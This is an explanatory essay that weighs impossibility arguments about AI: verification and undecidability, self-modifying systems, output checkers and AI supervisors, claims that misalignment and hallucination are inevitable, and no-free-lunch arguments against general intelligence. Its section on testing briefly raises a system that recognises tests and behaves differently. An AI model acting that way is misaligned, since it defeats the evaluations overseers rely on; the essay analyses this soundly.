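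Trying every input is hopeless in practice. There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible black-and-white pictures of just 28 by 28 pixels. A computer that had tried a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10³⁶. Melo and colleagues describe the problem as "decidable, though intractable".

However, a system can sometimes be verified without trying every input. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of small networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, each with 300 hidden units. They also showed that problems of this type probably take exponential time in the worst case. Gumbau Mezquita makes a similar point about checking a single finite system. But a worst-case result is again about all the systems in a class, and a particular system may be much easier to verify. For large language models, infeasibility is a more serious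 obstacle than undecidability, though no one has proved that verification will remain infeasible.

Running a language model in a loop can bring the halting problem back. A chatbot's program normally stops the model after a maximum number of words, but an agent runs the model repeatedly and may never finish. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that shuts the agent down after a fixed number of steps, or a penalty in its goal that grows the longer it runs. The counter stops the agent whatever the network computes, but the penalty works only if the agent pursues the goal it was given, which is part of what we wanted to verify.

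They also claim that if we can be sure a system halts, its other properties become decidable. That is true only if the inputs are limited too. For example, a program could read a number *n*, run *M* for *n* steps, and print 1 if *M* has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This program always halts, but to know whether it ever prints 1, we would have to know whether *M* stops. Setting one limit on the number of steps for all inputs solves this, because a program that stops within 1,000 steps can't read more than 1,000 symbols.

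Their most practical idea is to have a second program check each of the network's outputs and replace any unacceptable one with something harmless. If the checker is correct and always halts, nobody has to understand the network. Such a checker is easy to write when "acceptable" means that a probability lies between 0 and 1, but nobody has written a correct one for advice or computer code. Companies instead train neural networks to check these outputs, without a guarantee that the checks are correct.

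Gumbau Mezquita concedes that any one finite system is decidable, but argues that a guarantee for an AGI must cover *all* finite configurations, since nobody knows which one it will turn itself into. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can decide which statements hold in every finite structure. But some statements can still be proved for every size. For example, computer scientists have proved that certain sorting programs work on lists of any length. And a system that rewrites itself on one computer changes the contents of its memory but not the amount, so it remains a single finite system unless it can spread to other machines.

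### Systems that rewrite themselves

A system that is safe now may become unsafe after modifying itself. Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to this question. He proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether one modification by a given rule would leave its safety status unchanged. He then concludes that no algorithm can decide whether the next version of a program known to be safe will also be safe.

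His own example is a counterexample to this conclusion. In it, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input. The modified program gives no output for any input other than 0, so it is never safe. Someone who knows that the current version is safe therefore also knows that the next one won't be. The question in his theorem is undecidable here only because no procedure can tell, for every program, whether the *current* version is safe.

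A weaker claim is true. For some rules of modification, such as one in which the new version runs whatever program the old one has stored, no procedure can tell in every case whether a safe program will stay safe. But designers can choose the rule. Suppose a program's first version doubles its input and every revision doubles the result again. The program never stops changing, but all its versions print only even numbers. Gumbau Mezquita allows for such restrictions and counts them as a loss of generality. He also allows designers to require a proof before each change, though they must then wait for the proof and give up safe changes that are too hard to prove. These are real drawbacks, and whether they are acceptable is a practical question.

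He also argues that a second AI system can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because it would have to be just as powerful and would then need a supervisor of its own. He claims that a weaker checker can look at only a limited part of a system's behaviour. This is true of a checker that only runs tests, because a program can pass on every input up to *t* and fail on *t* + 1, however large *t* is. A checker that reads the code doesn't have this limit. One line of algebra covers all the outputs of the doubling program, and a simple program such as Lean can check proofs that only a much more capable system could have found.

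The argument about tests still matters, because developers evaluate today's large models mainly by testing them. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) goes further and claims that, under general conditions, any impossibility proved for perfect safety also holds when we allow a small margin of error. Testing is a counterexample if the margin is a share of the inputs. A system that fails on 0.1% of inputs or more has less than a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests, so passing them all is good evidence of a lower failure rate. This evidence covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, and it is worthless if the system can recognise a test and behave differently. Even a failure rate just under 0.1% could mean nearly a thousand failures in a million uses.

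### From unpredictable to misaligned

In *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that misalignment is inevitable. They argue that any AGI must be universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation, and that universal systems are unpredictable. They recommend a variety of competing AI systems that keep one another in check.

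The proof uses an agent that simulates a Turing machine *M* and whose outputs settle down if and only if *M* stops. No procedure can tell for every agent of this kind whether its outputs will settle down. The paper applies the result to this agent "and by extension, any LLM AI agent". But the proof rules out only a procedure that works for all such agents, and most agents don't simulate a Turing machine chosen to make them unpredictable.

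A stronger version of the argument concerns single programs. For some programs, such as one that runs any program it receives, no procedure can correctly predict for every input whether the program will stop. An AI system with unlimited memory that did whatever computation its users asked for would be such a program.

Even so, a system can be unpredictable in one respect and reliable in another. A web browser runs programs from millions of websites. No procedure can tell whether each of them will stop, but the browser can prevent them all from reading files on the user's disk. Browsers sometimes have faults that let a program through, but researchers have proved a guarantee of this type for the seL4 operating system kernel. If seL4 is set up correctly, a program running on it can't change memory it has no permission to change, whatever the program computes.

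The step from "nobody can decide whether it is aligned" to "it is misaligned" also fails. If no procedure can decide which systems are aligned, then none can decide which are misaligned, so someone could use the same reasoning to conclude that alignment is inevitable.

The published version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026), claims that perfect alignment is "mathematically unattainable", particularly for systems that approach AGI. It also reports an experiment in which language models debated ten ethical questions, producing 1,029 comments. Some participants were assigned to provoke the others. Commercial models rarely changed their positions, apparently because of their safety training, while openly available models changed theirs more often. This result is hard to reconcile with the preprint's claim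 that steering an AI system is impossible, since the companies seem to have steered theirs.

Competition between different AI systems may still be a good idea, but it needs a different argument to support it. The preprint argues that the chance of all the systems turning harmful together falls exponentially as their number grows. If three systems each had a 10% chance of turning harmful, the chance of all three doing so would be 0.1% only if the chances were independent. Developers train many models on similar text with similar methods, so one fault could easily affect several of them.

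### Claims that hallucination is inevitable

Some researchers use the same theorems to argue that language models will always hallucinate. In a well-known 2024 argument, Ziwei Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a computable function that gives the correct answers, and show that no model can learn all such functions (as summarised in Karpowicz, 2025, *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*).

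The proof lists all the models and defines the "correct" answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. The proof is sound, but it applies equally to pocket calculators, and it doesn't show that a model must be wrong about the capital of France. It also counts any answer other than the correct one as a hallucination, including "I don't know".

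Karpowicz also describes a 2024 argument in which Banerjee and colleagues apply Gödel's incompleteness theorem on the grounds that a model's training data are incomplete. If that summary is fair, the argument confuses two meanings of "incomplete", since Gödel's theorem isn't about missing data.

Karpowicz's own theorems are more careful. He treats a language model as an auction in which its parts compete to influence the answer. When the parts contest a fact that they all hold, he proves that the model can't have four properties at once:

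- It reports its knowledge truthfully.
- It is no more confident than its parts justify.
- It keeps every relevant part contributing.
- It gives the best answer that its knowledge allows.

Language models can become overconfident because they add up scores from their parts. Suppose two parts each favour the same word by odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Adding their scores multiplies the odds, so the model favours the word by 16 to 1, or 94%. That 94% is right if the parts have separate evidence, but too high if they rely on the same evidence.

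The theorems depend on conditions of this sort, and Karpowicz states that they are not "a proof that every model or every query must fail". He uses "hallucination" to mean excess confidence, so even a true answer can count as a hallucination. In his example, somebody asks how negotiations between two countries ended, and the model only has information that they were discussing trade. It could reply that they were negotiating a trade agreement but that it has no information about the outcome. That reply is true, and its only fault is that the user may find it unsatisfying. Karpowicz also compares his results to those of Gödel and Heisenberg, but only as "speculation to inspire future work".

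The most useful limit comes from statistics. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in 2024 that a calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. (A model is calibrated if, for example, the statements it considers 70% likely are true 70% of the time.) The theorem covers facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning resembles a method that Turing and I. J. Good developed for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If many facts have appeared only once, there are probably many more that haven't appeared at all.

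This limit applies to models that always produce an answer. Kalai and other colleagues extended the theory in 2025 and pointed out that hallucination isn't inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. A program that answers only from a list of known answers and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use in conversation.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes hallucinations partly to the tests that developers use. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with a 25% chance of being right scores 0.25 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so models learn to guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess scores −0.5 on average, and admitting ignorance is better.

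## The no-free-lunch theorems and the claim that general intelligence is impossible

Kalai and Vempala's limit on hallucination covers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If nothing in the world followed a pattern, nobody could do better than guess about anything they hadn't seen. The *no-free-lunch theorems* are a precise version of this idea, and some people cite them to argue that general intelligence is impossible.

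### Three inputs, two of them seen

David Wolpert published the no-free-lunch theorem about learning in 1996. A learner gets some inputs with their correct labels and is scored only on its guesses for the rest. Suppose there are finitely many inputs and every label is yes or no. If we average over all possible labellings, weighting each equally, every learner is right exactly 50% of the time.

There are eight ways to label three inputs, A, B and C, "yes" or "no". Suppose a learner sees the labels of A and B and guesses the label of C. If A and B are both "yes", two labellings are still possible, because C can be "yes" or "no". Any guess is right for one of them and wrong for the other. The same is true whatever labels A and B have, so every learner is right for four of the eight labellings.

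Now compare two learners. When A and B have the same label, the copier guesses that C has it too, and the contrarian guesses that it doesn't. When A and B differ, the copier guesses "yes" and the contrarian "no". Their average accuracy depends on how probable each labelling is (YYN means "yes" for A and B and "no" for C):

| Probabilities of the labellings | Copier | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| All eight equal | 50% | 50% |
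| YYY and NNN 35% each, the rest 5% each | 80% | 20% |
| YYN and NNY 35% each, the rest 5% each | 20% | 80% |
| YYY, YYN, NNY and NNN 25% each | 50% | 50% |

The copier does better if the three labels usually match, and the contrarian does better if C usually differs from both A and B. In the last row, the probabilities are unequal because A and B always match, but C's label is still a coin toss, so the copier and the contrarian tie.

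Each percentage in the table is the total probability of the labellings for which the learner is right. Wolpert (2020) gives a general formula of the same kind in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* and concludes that a learner does well to the extent that it is "aligned" with the world it learns about.

### The theorem about search

In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem for optimisation, the search for an input with a very high or very low value, such as the shortest delivery route. A search algorithm tries one input at a time and can use the values it has found to choose the next. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many inputs and values, that the algorithm never tries the same input twice, and that its score depends only on the values it finds. Every search algorithm then has the same average score across all possible functions from inputs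 to values, when each function is weighted equally.

The reason is the same as with the labels. Among the functions that fit everything the algorithm has found so far, each untried input has every possible value equally often, so it makes no difference which input the algorithm tries next. As Wolpert points out, an algorithm that searches for the lowest point by going downhill does no better on this average than one that goes uphill.

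Real algorithms don't always meet these conditions. *Social Algorithms* (2018) notes that some may revisit inputs, and *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that the theorem fails for functions of a real number, except in a few extreme cases. But a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so it can try only finitely many inputs. A more serious problem is that the theorem gives every possible function equal weight.

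Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, when the functions in a finite set are equally likely, all search algorithms tie on average exactly when the set is *closed under permutation*. This means that shuffling any function's values among the inputs always gives a function that is also in the set. Landscapes don't meet this condition. If we shuffled the heights on a map of Switzerland, neighbouring points would no longer have similar heights, and the result would not look like any landscape on Earth. An algorithm that uses this similarity can therefore beat random search on real landscapes.

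Igel and Toussaint add that closed sets are a negligible share of all sets of functions. For example, with four inputs and two values, only 32 of the 65,536 sets are closed. This argument is weaker than the one about landscapes because it counts all sets equally, and we have no more reason to do that than to count all functions equally.

### Chollet's essay

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, used the no-free-lunch theorem in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" to argue that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", because no problem-solving algorithm can beat chance across all possible problems. In his view, an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus and a human's in being human. An intelligence explosion seems to require a machine that can become ever more intelligent regardless of its situation, and on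 this view no such machine could exist. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the essay at length.

Chollet is right that no problem-solver, human or machine, can beat chance on average across all possible problems, weighted equally. By this measure, a doctor's diagnoses are no better than random guesses. If the theorem showed that machines can't be generally intelligent in any useful sense, it would also show that humans can't outperform chance at the things they do every day, which is false.

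Chollet could accept part of this, since he thinks human intelligence is specialised too. But then nobody has "general" intelligence, and an intelligence explosion doesn't require it. As a commenter in the forum discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* points out, a superintelligent machine only has to outperform people in this universe, even if both would be helpless in a random one.

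Yudkowsky's reply explains how one learner can be more general than another without beating chance everywhere. His example is predicting the tosses of a coin that may be biased. One forecaster always gives heads a probability of 73%. Another uses Laplace's rule, which after *M* heads and *N* tails gives the next head a probability of

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After four heads and no tails, for example, the rule gives heads 5/6. We can compare forecasters by how many bits they need to record the tosses, since a result that a forecaster gave probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. For 100 tosses the totals are:

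| Heads in 100 tosses | Always 50% | Always 73% | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100 | 179 | 41 |
| 50 | 100 | 117 | 103 |
| 73 | 100 | 84 | 87 |
| 90 | 100 | 60 | 51 |

Laplace's rule does slightly worse than the specialist on the coin the specialist was made for, and slightly worse than guessing on a fair coin. But it saves at least about half the bits when the coin is strongly biased either way. No rule can save bits on every sequence, because the probabilities it gives to all the sequences must add up to 1. Laplace's rule uses extra bits mostly on sequences with a nearly even mix of heads and tails, and it uses very few extra bits on those.

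People are more general than Laplace's rule, since they would also notice if a coin kept repeating heads, tails, tails. Solomonoff induction is, in principle, more general still. It considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight, but no computer can carry it out in full.

This is a good answer to Chollet's use of the theorem, but it doesn't show that an intelligence explosion will happen, and Yudkowsky says he is only judging Chollet's arguments. Some of those arguments don't depend on the theorem, such as the claim that children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees with Chollet that great influence usually takes more than intelligence, but disagrees about the pace of progress. Barak thinks science accelerates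 because each advance supplies tools for the next, a kind of feedback that growth models describe better than the theorem does.

Erik Hoel, then at Columbia University, made a related argument in 2017. *Intelligence is not Artificial* quotes him as writing, "Superintelligence is a free lunch, and there are no free lunches." Hoel thinks evolution always trades one ability for another, so an organism that becomes better suited to one environment becomes less suited to others. Biology certainly has trade-offs, but they come from constraints such as the energy a brain uses, and *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that these need not limit machines. The trade-off in the theorem is different, because a learner can improve on every problem that anyone will ever meet while getting worse only on problems that never come up.

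### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 the researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the concept "makes absolutely no sense", because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialised. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that his main example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

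LeCun doesn't mention the theorem in the remarks that The Decoder quotes. Hassabis did bring it up, conceding that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. He argued for generality on the grounds that a system like the brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

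The theorem doesn't contradict Hassabis's claim about what is possible in theory. If there are finitely many inputs, enough data would include all of them and leave the learner nothing to guess. But nobody has that much data. There are about 10²³⁶ black-and-white pictures of just 28 by 28 pixels, and 2 to the power 10²³⁶ ways to assign the labels "yes" and "no" to them. A human brain has something like 10¹⁴ connections. Even if each could store 100 bits, a brain could be in at most 2 to the power 10¹⁶ states, so it could represent only a tiny fraction of the labellings.

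In that sense LeCun is right that we are specialised. But nearly all of those labellings follow no pattern, so the only way to describe one is to list its 10²³⁶ answers. Nobody needs to learn a labelling like that, and no machine could learn one.

Much of the disagreement is about the word "general". LeCun had already called "artificial general intelligence" a misnomer in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, and *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* interprets his complaint as purely about terminology. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that he made a more substantial claim in May 2026, that today's language models aren't intelligent because real intelligence means solving new problems without training for them. Researchers can test how well models handle new problems, but the theorem doesn't predict the result.

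### Does the world suit its learners?

Critics of the argument usually reply that the world is not random. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) give an example in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. If all sequences of 0s and 1s were equally likely, then even after a million 1s the next element would be as likely to be 0 as 1, which hardly anyone believes.

Wolpert objects that this reply is incomplete. In the table of copiers and contrarians, both middle rows describe a world with a pattern, but the copier wins in one and loses in the other. So we can't choose between the learners just by knowing that there is some pattern.

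Wolpert illustrates the theorems with *cross-validation*, a standard way to choose between learners. Researchers set aside part of their data, train each learner on the rest, and keep the one that best predicts that part. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the worst one instead, and it does just as well as cross-validation when averaged over all labellings. No sensible scientist would use it, but Wolpert says nobody has managed to state exactly what we assume about the world when we reject it.

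So a good reply to Chollet has to show that real problems have the kind of pattern that real learners look for. Goldblum and colleagues try to show this with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Most data have no short program, because there are far fewer short programs than possible pieces of data. For example, at most one bit string in 512 has a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string itself.

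Unlike uniformly random data, real data often have structure that makes them compressible. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, including the program needed to restore it. When they shuffled the contents first, the same method needed 837 megabytes, which means that much of the saving came from the order of the text. A collection of recorded speech compressed to 8.36 gigabytes in its original order and 9.69 gigabytes when shuffled.

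A learner needs the labels to follow a pattern. Any network that predicts labels better than chance can also compress them, because labels it predicts well take fewer bits to record. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of most of their datasets this way, even counting the bits needed to describe the network. They also proved that this almost never works with random labels. With a million random yes-or-no labels, a network that takes 10,000 bits to describe can save only about 1% of the bits, even on labels it has already seen.

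Their most striking experiment used networks designed for pictures. These networks expect nearby pixels to be related. Goldblum and colleagues gave them tables of data about things like airline delays and clicks on adverts, with each column turned into a pixel, so that neighbouring pixels had nothing special to do with each other. The networks still predicted new cases well. A theorem explains most of this success. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new cases exceeds the error rate on the *n* training examples by no more than

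√[(*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*]

where *K* is the number of bits in the shortest description of the trained network. With a million examples, a *K* of 10,000 and a δ of 1%, that is about 6 percentage points.

This guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training examples, but it assumes nothing about the labelling. It is compatible with Wolpert's theorem because, if the labels are random, a network with a short description almost never fits the training examples, so the guarantee is useless. It becomes useful when such a network does fit, which depends on the data.

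### Do networks prefer simple answers?

Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether language models assign higher probability to simple sequences. They generated number sequences from small formulas, such as (2 + *i*) × *i*, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula needed to generate it got longer, and this bias towards simplicity was stronger in the largest version of the model than in much smaller ones.

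GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, so the researchers also tested untrained GPT-2 models, whose parameters are random. Each model generated 100,000 sequences of 100 symbols, using only two different symbols. The researchers measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces the whole sequence when repeated.

| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
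|---|---|
| Pure chance | 98.36 |
| GPT-2 Base, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Large, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Base, trained | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained | 46.34 |

Goldblum and colleagues emphasise that even the untrained models differ from chance, with an extremely low p-value. But the difference is less than half a percent, and with 100,000 sequences even a tiny difference would be statistically significant. Nearly all of the preference for simplicity in the long sequences comes from training. The untrained models' preference was clearer in sequences of only 10 symbols.

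People often take the theorems to mean that each kind of problem needs its own learner. To test this, Goldblum and colleagues combined GoogLeNet, a small image network, with a larger one called ViT. They added up the two networks' scores for each label and penalised any weight on the larger network, so that the combination would use it only where it helped. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 labels, and ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs. The percentages of correct labels were:

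| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| ViT | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
| Both combined | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |

The combination matched the better network on two collections and fell 3 points short on the other. Running both networks takes more computation than running one, but nobody had to choose between them by hand.

These experiments cover a limited number of datasets, and Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove mathematically what real-world data are like. Wolpert had already objected that earlier work of this kind merely assumes a world in which short programs are more likely. This is an assumption, but the compression results are evidence that it holds for the data people use. We can't prove that it will continue to hold. David Hume raised that problem in the eighteenth century, and it applies to people as much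 as to machines.

### Assumptions and benchmarks

The theorems do show that every learner needs assumptions, so no AI system learns from data alone. The copier is built on the assumption that labels tend to match, and a network designed for pictures is built on the assumption that nearby pixels are related. But an assumption can be very broad, as Laplace's rule shows, so needing one doesn't limit a system to a narrow range of tasks.

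The theorems also apply to rankings of AI systems. *Social Algorithms* points out that researchers usually compare search algorithms on fewer than 100 test problems, so their rankings hold only for those problems. The same is true of language models. Suppose model X scores 90% on a programming test and 60% on a law test, while model Y scores 70% and 80%. Both average 75%. If we add a second programming test on which they score the same as on the first, X averages 80% and Y about 73%. Adding a second law test instead would have put Y ahead. Weighting every possible problem equally wouldn't produce a neutral ranking, since all systems would tie. Anyone who uses an average to choose a system should therefore check that the tests resemble the work they want it to do.
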